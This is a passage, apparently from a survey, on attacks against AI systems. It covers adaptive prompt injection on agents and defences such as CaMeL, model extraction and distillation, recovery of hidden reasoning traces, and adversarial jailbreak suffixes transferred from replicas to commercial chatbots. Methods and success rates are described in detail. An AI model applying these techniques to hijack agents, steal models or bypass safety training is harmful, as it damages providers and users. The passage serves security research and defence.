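Other recent results fit this explanation. *IterInject* (2026) tested four open models, including Qwen3.5-27B, on a simpler benchmark. Fixed injections almost never worked, but injections that the attacker revised after each failure succeeded in 33% to 90% of cases. Success rates per attempt are much lower. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that people in a public competition succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model.

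### An attacker with less information

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker a lot of help, including access to the detector's confidence when attacking detectors. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a more ordinary attacker, an outsider who doesn't know which defence is running and sees only how many times each injection works. The same injection has to work on agents with different user requests. A language model uses the scores so far to suggest why some injections failed and write a new one. This process runs for only six rounds.

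This attacker did less damage, but it still sometimes got past defences that had looked safe. On GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 28% of the time against PIGuard, up from 0% with the fixed attack, and 33.4% of the time against a filter called DataFilter, up from 12.6%. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard held its success rate to 4.6%.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user's request leaves more open. They sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three groups. Some requests specify everything, such as changing an address to one that the user gives. Others name the action but leave details to a document, such as paying the bill in a file. A few leave the action itself open, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. Without a defence, the fixed attack hijacked GPT-4o-mini in 43%, 64% and 88% of cases respectively.

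Detectors perform worst on requests that leave the action open, because an injection on a to-do list can look like just another item. Under the adaptive attack, PIGuard missed 54% of the injections in these open requests, compared with 17% when the user had specified everything. An overall average can therefore understate the risk for people who delegate a lot.

### Training models to rank instructions

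One defense against these attacks is to train the model to give some sources more authority than others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares existing models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes that when two instructions conflict, a model should follow the one from the more privileged source. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, then any in outside data.

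OpenAI's researchers wrote artificial conflicts between these levels and used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback to train GPT-3.5 to resolve them correctly. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises a violation more heavily when it overrides a more important level.

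The ranking depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that models also learn to trust privileged labels from ordinary chat data, in which they nearly always follow the system prompt. If the product's software mislabels a web page as user input, this training makes an injection on that page more powerful. The ChatInject attack has a similar effect, using forged labels inside a tool's output.

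This kind of training need not make a model less useful. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to follow the user's request instead of instructions in outside data. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, it completed 73% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, while the original Llama model completed 57%. In AgentDyn, it completed 55%, and 9% of attacks succeeded.

However, training does not guarantee protection, as the 96% under adaptive attack shows. Nasr and colleagues blame training on fixed or weak attacks. In research on image classifiers, training gave real robustness only when it kept searching for new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. OpenAI's training with GPT-Red is closer to that approach.

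### Detectors

A detector reads each piece of outside text before the agent does and removes or blocks anything that looks like an injection. It works with any model, but it can remove text that the agent needs. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, either Protect AI or PIGuard cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's usefulness on AgentDojo from 74% to 39%.

Long tasks make false alarms more costly. Suppose a detector wrongly blocks 5% of harmless texts, and each blocked text ruins the task. An agent that reads seven texts will then fail about 30% of the time with no attacker present. AgentDyn's tasks are long and also contain helpful instructions, which detectors easily mistake for attacks. Li and colleagues got these results with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the fixed attack:

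| Defence | Usefulness without attack | Usefulness under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 57% | 21% |
| Spotlighting | 58% | 53% | 17% |
| PromptGuard | 58% | 17% | 15% |
| PIGuard | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| Protect AI | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| DRIFT | 37% | 33% | 1% |
| Progent | 25% | 16% | 2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With only 60 tasks, the difference between 52% and 58% is probably noise, but the much larger losses are real. PIGuard and Protect AI stopped nearly every attack but also blocked nearly all of the agent's work. PromptGuard did not reduce the agent's work when there were no attacks. Under attack, it discarded whole documents along with the injections in them, and most attacks that succeeded against the undefended agent still got through.

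Detectors offer no guarantee either. Nasr and colleagues still think them worth having, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks.

### Separating control from data

System-level defences limit what the agent can do, even if an injection fools the model. DRIFT and Progent set rules for the agent's tool calls based on the user's request, and can adjust them as the work proceeds. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that in Progent's own evaluation on AgentDojo, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while usefulness fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. How well these rules work depends on the model that writes them. In AgentDyn, which has larger sets of tools, Progent blocked almost everything the agent needed.

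CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, makes a stricter separation. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise Tuesday's minutes and send the summary to Anna:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the minutes, has them summarised and emails the summary to Anna.
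2. An interpreter runs the program. It passes the minutes to a second model, which writes the summary but has no access to tools.
3. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks security policies. One policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read it.

An injection in the minutes can spoil the summary, but it can't add a second email or change the recipient, because the planning model never reads the minutes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that outside data can determine which branch of the program runs but can't create a new one. The guarantee comes from the design and doesn't depend on how cleverly the attacker writes. Nasr and colleagues left such defences out of their experiments because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios.

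The guarantee has large gaps without the policies in step 4. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests of CaMeL with policy checks turned off. In one, a user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that carried out whatever the file said, which gave control back to the attacker. In another group of tests, 138 of 141 injections succeeded. With the policies turned on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

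Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness vary widely. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, CaMeL's developers reported that it solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's released code and reran it. No attack succeeded in 629 cases, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's researchers were comparing CaMeL with their own system, so they had little reason to get the best out of it. Ma and colleagues also found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but that it reduced usefulness the most on four of their five models.

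CaMeL's 0% in AgentDyn is an extreme case because every task there requires a change of plan, which CaMeL forbids. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much everyday office work CaMeL could handle. Li and colleagues also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation. A real product could ask when its plan runs out, though this would be somewhat less convenient for the user.

No separation of this kind can stop every attack. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and an attacker has changed the account number in that file, the agent will follow the user's plan and pay the attacker. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. *The LLMbda Calculus* treats it as part of a limit shared by such systems, since several that were designed independently have failed on the same few cases.

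The guarantee can also break when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL but no extra policies. The main agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. An injection in the database couldn't influence either of the first two agents. But the main agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

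This weakness would hardly have shown in an average score. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own copy. Peters-Gill and colleagues reduced the rate to 0.0% by sending instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. This made the agents less useful, though only modestly so for the strongest models.

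## Experiments that copy a model to test how much can be stolen

A competitor can pay for an agent's answers and train a replica on them, even if the agent ignores every injected instruction. Red teams also build replicas to measure how much a thief could copy.

### How to train a replica

The basic experiment has three steps:

1. The tester chooses queries x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and sends them to the target f.
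2. The tester records each output, yᵢ = f(xᵢ).
3. The tester trains a replica g, with weights θ, to minimise the average loss L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(g(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ). Here ℓ measures how far the replica's output is from the target's output for the same query.

For language models, ℓ is usually the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the replica gives to each token in the target's answer. Suppose the answer has two tokens, and the replica at first gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8, or about 0.92. If training raises the probabilities to 0.90 and 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.16. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer to the question, so the replica learns the target's mistakes along with its knowledge.

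*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure as the simplest form of distillation, in which the target is the teacher and the replica is the student. Developers often distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that this causes little loss of performance. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) calls distillation adversarial when someone systematically uses a model's outputs or reasoning without authorisation to train, reproduce or improve another model.

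### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy is the share of questions that the replica answers correctly. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. Suppose the target answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, the replica answers 760 correctly, and they give the same answer to 700. The replica's accuracy is 76% and its fidelity is 70%. One way to get these totals is:

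| | Replica right | Replica wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target right | 660 | 140 |
| Target wrong | 100 | 100 (40 with the same wrong answer) |

The replica is 95% as accurate as the target, yet it gives a different answer to 300 questions.

A fidelity of 70% does not by itself prove copying, because two unrelated models with these accuracies would both be right on about 61% of the questions (0.8 × 0.76) if their errors were independent. Real models tend to get the same questions wrong, which would raise this figure. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying, since unrelated models can agree on a right answer simply because it is right.

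A copied model is accurate if its answers are correct, and has fidelity if its answers match the original's, including the mistakes. A thief who wants a rival product needs only accuracy, but one preparing attacks on the original needs fidelity. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, define fidelity more strictly, as near-equivalence on every valid input. No finite test can confirm this for a language model, so experimenters usually measure agreement on a sample.

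### From simple classifiers to ChatGPT

The first targets were simple enough to steal exactly. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr and colleagues (2016) attacked commercial services that returned a probability with each prediction. Some of the models used logistic regression, which computes ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, where p is the probability, the x values describe the input, and the w values and b are the secret parameters. Each query gives the attacker one linear equation, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to find all d + 1 parameters.

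With two input values, for example, the attacker needs three queries to recover the model itself. If the left side is −1 for the input (0, 0), then b = −1. If it is 1 for (1, 0), then w₁ = 2, and if it is −0.5 for (0, 1), then w₂ = 0.5.

Later researchers extended exact extraction to small neural networks, but Carlini and colleagues give several reasons these methods fail on commercial language models. Their input is made of tokens, which an attacker can't change by tiny amounts. The models are also far larger, contain components that the methods can't handle, and return numbers with limited precision. Anyone who wants to copy a whole language model therefore has to train a replica.

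*Thieves on Sesame Street!* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2020) showed that nonsensical queries can be enough to copy a model. The targets were versions of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned for tasks such as answering questions about a passage. The researchers sent them mostly random sequences of words and trained their own copies of BERT on the outputs. A few hundred dollars' worth of queries could produce a replica only slightly worse than the target. But the target and replica both started from a public model that had already learned a lot about language, so the queries only had to transfer what the fine-tuning had added.

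Copying ChatGPT was harder, because its starting model was secret and much better than the open ones. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the replicas were about as good as ChatGPT. But in targeted tests, the replicas closed little or none of the gap between the original open models and ChatGPT, except on tasks the training data covered heavily. They had picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident style, which the raters mistook for knowledge. Starting from a better open model helped more than training on more of ChatGPT's answers.

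In any such experiment, it is useful to measure how much of the gap between the student's score and the target's score distillation closes. If the student scores S before distillation and R afterwards, and the target scores T, the share closed is (R − S)/(T − S). For example, if S = 50, R = 56 and T = 80, distillation has closed 20% of the gap. The score of 56 alone would overstate the theft, because the student already scored 50 before training on any stolen answers.

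### How output scores reveal a model's width

A replica imitates the target's behaviour but reveals none of its weights. Carlini and colleagues found a way to recover some of a language model's weights using a mathematical property of its last layer.

Before generating each token, a model converts the preceding text into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. The length h is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The last layer computes a score (logit) for every token in the vocabulary by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix W, which has one row per token and h columns. The vocabulary is much larger than h. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096.

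Take a tiny model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), and suppose three prompts produce the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0). The scores are:

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 10 |

An attacker who sees only these scores can work out that the third column is twice the second minus the first. Further prompts would add columns that are also combinations of the first two, because every hidden state contains only two numbers. The rank of a table is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 2, which is the hidden dimension.

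In general, the table of scores for n prompts is Q = W·H, where each column of H is the hidden state for one prompt. H has only h rows, so the rank of Q is at most h. It is exactly h if W and H both have rank h, which is very likely once the attacker has sent more than h varied prompts.

Because of rounding errors, real columns are never exact combinations of each other. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which splits a table into independent patterns and measures the strength of each. After the first h patterns, the strength drops abruptly to the level of rounding error. They tested the method on six open models, whose hidden dimensions are known, and it was accurate to within 1 for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and further analysis showed that this model effectively has only 757 dimensions.

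The decomposition also recovers W, up to a change of coordinates. For example, doubling every number in W and halving every hidden state would leave the scores the same, so no query could reveal the difference. After correcting for the change of coordinates, the errors in the recovered matrices were about 30 to 670 times smaller than those of a random matrix.

The researchers knew of no commercial service that returned every token's score. Some returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens, and the researchers could reconstruct the full list of scores from many such replies. They recovered the entire last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and confirmed that the hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering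 its entire last layer would cost under $2,000.

OpenAI approved the extraction in advance, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the stolen matrix has about 131 million entries, or roughly 2% of the weights, and nobody could run a chatbot on it alone. But the width gives a clue to a model's total size, which companies often keep secret.

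A follow-up, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), explores what else can be learned from the scores, building on a refinement that Carlini and colleagues proposed. The final normalisation step places the hidden states on a sphere, so the scores lie on an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). Fitting this shape removes about half of the remaining uncertainty in W, leaving W unknown only up to a rotation or reflection.

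The follow-up also examines the layer just before the last one. Hidden states may vary in fewer ways than the rank suggests, just as a circle takes up two dimensions but a single number specifies a point on it. This would reveal that the layer is narrow and tell an attacker more about the model's design, but it is still far from a copy of the weights.

### What reasoning traces add

Imitation works better when the student model is trained on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. A student trained only on the answer to 17 × 24, which is 408, may learn little beyond that one fact. A reasoning trace might include the steps 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, which give the student a method for other products too. Partly for this reason, major providers hide the full traces of their reasoning models and show customers only a summary and the final answer.

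OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an experiment on how much a teacher model's exact reasoning traces add to what a student model can learn from it. The company was concerned that a student could learn offensive cybersecurity skills from harmless outputs. It trained two students, both starting from the same pretrained model, on a teacher's work on programming and defensive security tasks. One learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that customers see. The other learned from the exact reasoning traces. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning.

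OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report on the study, gives the outcome:

| Stage of training | Student that did better |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | Usually the one with exact traces |
| After reinforcement learning, with the most computing power tested | The one with exact traces |
| After reinforcement learning, with less computing power | The one with summaries |

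Computing power here means what the student can use while answering a question. A plausible explanation is that exact traces taught the student to reason at length, which helps only if it has enough computing power to do so. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the lasting advantage slightly more broadly, as holding at "higher inference budgets".

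OpenAI sees the results as a sign that hiding reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. This is fair for a thief who can use a lot of computing power for each answer, but the summary student led at smaller compute budgets, so the results are weak evidence for hiding traces in general. The two press accounts rank the students without giving their scores, so they don't show how large the protection is.

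Comparing these students also can't show how much they gained from the visible outputs, because both learned from the teacher. Measuring that would require a third student trained with the same reinforcement learning but no data from the teacher. If this student did nearly as well as the other two, neither the theft nor hiding the traces would matter much.

### How well the traces stay hidden

OpenAI also tested its safeguards for hidden reasoning, using automated attackers built on six different models that adapted to the system's responses. The average attack success rates were:

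| What the attacker tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The updated safeguards include training the model to refuse to reveal its reasoning and adding classifiers that check inputs and outputs. The two columns differ in both model and safeguards, so the improvement may not come from the safeguards alone.

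An average rate is more useful here than for jailbreaks, because a jailbreaker may want only one dangerous answer, while someone training a student model needs many traces. If the figures are rates per attempt, 10,000 attempts on earlier requests would have recovered about 5,400 traces under the original safeguards and about 20 under the new ones. As with GPT-Red, though, a low rate against OpenAI's own attackers does little to predict whether a new method would succeed.

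Outside researchers had found one such method a few months earlier. In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that an ordinary customer could recover hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The providers had sent this reasoning to customers in encrypted form, and the researchers obtained readable text without access to the providers' internal systems.

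The researchers had no original traces to compare with the recovered ones, so on 120 programming problems they compared the length of each recovered trace with the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported. The lengths matched closely for most problems. This doesn't prove that the words matched, but the recovered text was also more detailed than the official summaries and sometimes included sensitive information that was not in the user's input.

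The weakness also threatened privacy, because developers had posted records of their sessions online without knowing what the encrypted blocks in them contained. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 of these blocks and found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys. They also found that hidden reasoning could contain hazardous information even when the model refused in its visible answer.

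The team reported the problem to the providers before publication. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses, and the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks after the providers acknowledged the report, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had begun work on short-term mitigations, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*.

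### Defences that fade with further training

Developers can also try to make their outputs less useful to a student model. Researchers usually judge such a defence by how badly the student performs immediately after distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that this test gives a false sense of security, because a capable thief would then train the student with reinforcement learning.

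Their first experiments support this threat model. They trained several language models on mathematics problems in different ways. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best. A thief who wants the strongest model therefore has good reason to use both.

Distillation helps because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the student sometimes produces. Suppose a student solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training uses eight attempts at a time. The chance that any of the eight succeeds is less than 1%, so there is almost never a success to reward. If distillation raises the success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to about 34%. A test would still show the student failing 95% of the time, but reinforcement learning would now have successes to reward.

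Javaheri and colleagues then tested a defence from *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025). The defence shifts the teacher's probabilities for each next token towards tokens that make the text worse for training. This also makes the teacher's own answers worse. In the test, low, mild and high settings cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%.

Immediately after distillation, students trained on the altered text did worse than one trained on normal text. After reinforcement learning, the low and mild settings made almost no difference. These students also did better than one trained only with reinforcement learning, so the thief still benefited from the altered text. The high setting still hurt the student, but mainly because the teacher had become so bad. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10% loss in the teacher's performance would probably be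 too much for a commercial service.

Summaries lost much of their protective effect in the same way. In a test with an open teacher, Javaheri and colleagues trained one student on the teacher's full traces and another on approximate traces that a weak model had reconstructed from summaries and answers. The second student did worse after distillation, but after reinforcement learning the two performed essentially equally on the harder problems. Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. Summaries from a Gemini model also helped a student, but the researchers didn't have its full traces for comparison.

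These students had at most 3 billion parameters, and all the tasks were in mathematics. OpenAI studied programming and security, and found that exact traces kept an advantage when the student had the most computing power. Differences in tasks, models or computing power could explain why the results don't quite match. But in both studies, further training removed at least part of the advantage of exact traces.

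Ma, Yeoh and colleagues tested another defence, which rewrites a reasoning trace before the customer sees it. The rewrite is meant to keep the answer correct while making the trace poor training data for a copy. Some versions use gradients to find the changes, but instructing a language model to rewrite the trace was enough to make distillation much less effective. The teacher's performance stayed the same or improved, which is an advantage over altered sampling.

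It is uncertain whether this protection would survive reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues know of no earlier study that trained the student model further before judging a defence. They expect subtle changes to the text to be fragile, since such patterns often disappear when someone rephrases it. They argue more broadly that any output with enough information to explain a solution to a customer also has enough to teach a student model. For example, a researcher who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a thief training a model to prove theorems.

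This argument is weaker for topics that few customers need. A provider can block a whole dangerous topic, as Anthropic does with cybersecurity questions to Claude Fable 5, and a student model can't learn from answers the teacher model never gives. Javaheri and colleagues consider this a sensible compromise. However, blocking a topic doesn't stop the transfer that concerned OpenAI, in which a student learns offensive skills from harmless programming work.

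### Planted signals and traffic detectors

A developer that can't prevent copying may still be able to detect it, for example by planting information in the outputs that a model trained on them would pick up. Krishna and colleagues tested an early version, in which the service gives wrong answers to a few randomly chosen queries and records them. If a suspect model later gives the same wrong answers, it probably learned them from the service. However, honest customers also get some of the wrong answers.

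Later methods hide the signal in harmless choices of wording. Suppose a teacher model chooses between two equally good expressions 100 times, following a secret pattern. An unrelated model should match the pattern about 50 times. If a suspect model matches it 70 times, the chance of an unrelated model getting at least 70 matches is about 1 in 25,000. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues put such a watermark into rewritten traces and reliably detected it in student models with essentially no false alarms.

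A stronger watermark is easier to detect but tends to make the text worse. Detection is also harder when the developer doesn't know which prompts the student trained on. Krishna and colleagues found that their watermark worked against a naive thief but not against a more sophisticated one, who could, for example, train the replica further on different data. Reinforcement learning is an obvious next test for newer watermarks because it weakened altered sampling.

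Other detectors look for signs of copying in the queries. Krishna and colleagues tried a classifier that separates nonsense queries from real ones, but it again failed against a more careful thief. A single query is weak evidence of copying because a thief can ask the same questions as an ordinary customer. Javaheri and colleagues expect detectors to work better when they examine many related queries together.

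The difficulty is recognising which queries are related. A thief who sends a million queries through 5,000 accounts needs only 200 per account, which looks like normal use. Providers can look for coordinated behaviour across accounts, as OpenAI does, but Javaheri and colleagues believe that existing systems mostly identify such a campaign after the thief has collected the data. They call for real-time detectors, which nobody has yet tested in a comparable experiment.

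### From a laboratory replica to a real theft

With a laboratory replica, an experimenter can measure how much of a student's improvement came from the stolen data by training a second student the same way without it. Suppose the target scores 80, and a student scores 50 before any training and 68 after distillation and reinforcement learning. The theft appears to have closed 60% of the gap. But if a second student reaches 62 through reinforcement learning alone, the thief could have gained 12 of the 18 points without stealing anything, and the stolen data added only 6.

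The experiment also shows what a thief with the same access, skill and resources could achieve, and a thief with more could do better. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the thief obtains and how much computing power is available to train it. Real thieves may use far larger students than these experiments did. They can also alternate distillation and reinforcement learning several times, as DeepSeek did when it developed its R1 model, or use the target to grade the student's answers instead of training the student to imitate it. An experiment in which a small replica stays weak is therefore poor evidence that a large company would fail to copy the model.

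A laboratory replica cannot establish that a particular company has copied a model, because there is usually no version of the suspect model trained without the disputed data, and its developer may not reveal what went into the training. Panfilov and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by giving open models the first few words of proprietary models' reasoning traces on 90 questions. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, often continued the traces in ways strikingly similar to the originals. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the US company Thinking Machines, did not resemble Claude in this way.

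The contrast makes it less likely that all reasoning models simply sound alike. Other explanations are still possible, such as similar training methods or Claude's text reaching Moonshot through public data, and the researchers accept that their comparison "cannot causally establish distillation". A watermark would be stronger evidence if it survived later training.

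## Experiments that carry attacks from a replica to the original

A red team that has trained a replica can also practise attacks on it. The team has the replica's weights, so it can calculate which changes to a prompt would make an attack more likely to work. It can make as many attempts as its computers can run, without usage limits or the risk of losing an account, and its failed attacks can't harm users of the live service. GPT-Red's rehearsal on a simulated vending machine had similar advantages.

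An attack found on a replica transfers if it also works on the original. The transfer rate is the share of successful attacks on the replica that also work on the original. Many experiments avoid training a replica by using an ordinary open model instead, but that model may resemble the original less.

### From image classifiers to translation systems

The method began with image classifiers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues trained substitute networks on 2,000 labels from a target, then looked for small changes to an input that would make a substitute misclassify it. Attacks transferred better from substitutes whose gradients (which show how changing each part of the input affects the error) more often pointed in the same direction as the target's. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), the same team used 800 queries to attack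 commercial services. Amazon's service misclassified 96.19% of the altered inputs, and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

These rates are high partly because any wrong label counted as a success, whereas an attack on a language model usually has to produce a particular kind of answer.

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, trained replicas of the English–German translators from Google, Bing and Systran. They used the replicas' gradients to find word changes that would reverse the meaning of part of a translation. On the Google replica, this worked for 175 of 200 sentences (87.5%). About 38 of those 175 also worked on Google's translator, a transfer rate of 22%. Across the three services and two kinds of attack, transfer rates ranged from 11% to 23%.

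Some attacks would have transferred without a replica. When the researchers attacked a translation model trained on public data instead of Google's output, 8.8% of the successful attacks also worked on Google. In a simulation with their own models, attacks from a replica transferred to the original 38% of the time, compared with 11.5% between two models trained on separate halves of a dataset. By this rough comparison, imitation raised the transfer rate by about 26 percentage points.

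### Suffixes that worked on ChatGPT

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known transfer experiment on chat models. Their program adds a suffix, a string of mostly meaningless tokens, to a harmful request. It searches for a suffix that makes the model start its answer by agreeing, because a model that starts that way usually continues. At each step, the program uses gradients to find promising token swaps, tries a sample of them and keeps the best.

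To find suffixes that would transfer, Zou and colleagues ran the search on 25 requests and several open models at once. They used two sizes of a model called Vicuna, and in one run they added two sizes of another called Guanaco. They then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests to commercial models:

| Target | Plain request | Suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Best of four suffixes for each request |
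|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

These are success rates per goal. The last column shows the rates when the attacker has up to four tries. PaLM-2's rates are not comparable with the others, because the researchers sampled eight of its answers to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful.

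Zou and colleagues suggest that the attack worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it a kind of replica. This can't be the whole explanation, because suffixes from Vicuna alone did just as well on GPT-4 and almost as well on Google's PaLM-2. The researchers also suspected that a filter in Claude's chat interface stopped some prompts before they reached the model.

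They also noticed that a longer search could make transfer worse. Success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the suffix's fit to the open models was still improving slightly. The attack that works best on a copy may therefore not work best on the original.

### Failures to reproduce strong transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tested its suffixes on 13 open models. They measured how much each suffix increased the share of harmful answers compared with the plain request. The average increase was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and a version of Starling 7B, all of which had safety training based on preferences between answers. Suffixes found on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5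 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They claim only that this search doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that such suffixes are impossible.

Some of these failures are weak evidence about transfer itself. Suffixes tuned directly on Llama 2 13B increased its harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points, so there was hardly any successful attack to transfer.

Meade and colleagues trained a replica on the answers of Llama 2 7B. Without an attack, the replica gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests on average across five benchmarks, while the original gave none. But models that had learned to refuse from examples alone, as this replica had, were much easier to break with suffixes than models trained on preferences. A replica can therefore refuse the same plain requests as the original and still have weaknesses the original lacks, and attacks that exploit those weaknesses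 won't transfer.

### The shared-representation explanation

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) propose that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how a model represents a prompt internally. If so, jailbreaks should transfer best between models that represent prompts in similar ways.

To measure similarity, the researchers gave two models the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed its 100 nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the other prompts with the closest internal representations. The similarity score is the number of neighbours on both models' lists divided by the number on either. If the lists share 50 neighbours on average, the score is about 50/150, or 0.33.

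The researchers then tested 20 open models on 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 methods to 313 harmful requests, and sampled ten answers to each prompt. A jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. The prediction was generally better for more similar models, and it was never poor for a highly similar pair. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many jailbreaks, so similarity can't be the only reason for transfer.

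Similar models often have similar training data, which could explain the correlation, so Angell and colleagues tried to increase similarity directly. In each of three pairs of open models from different families, they trained one model (the student) on the other's (the target's) answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained the student on its own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them. In the pair with the largest gain, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the average number of shared neighbours went from about 44 to 59 in 100.

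Distillation increased transfer in all three pairs, both for the existing jailbreaks and for new suffixes tuned on the student. The target received no harmful requests while the student was training, so a provider that looks only for them would miss an attacker's preparations.

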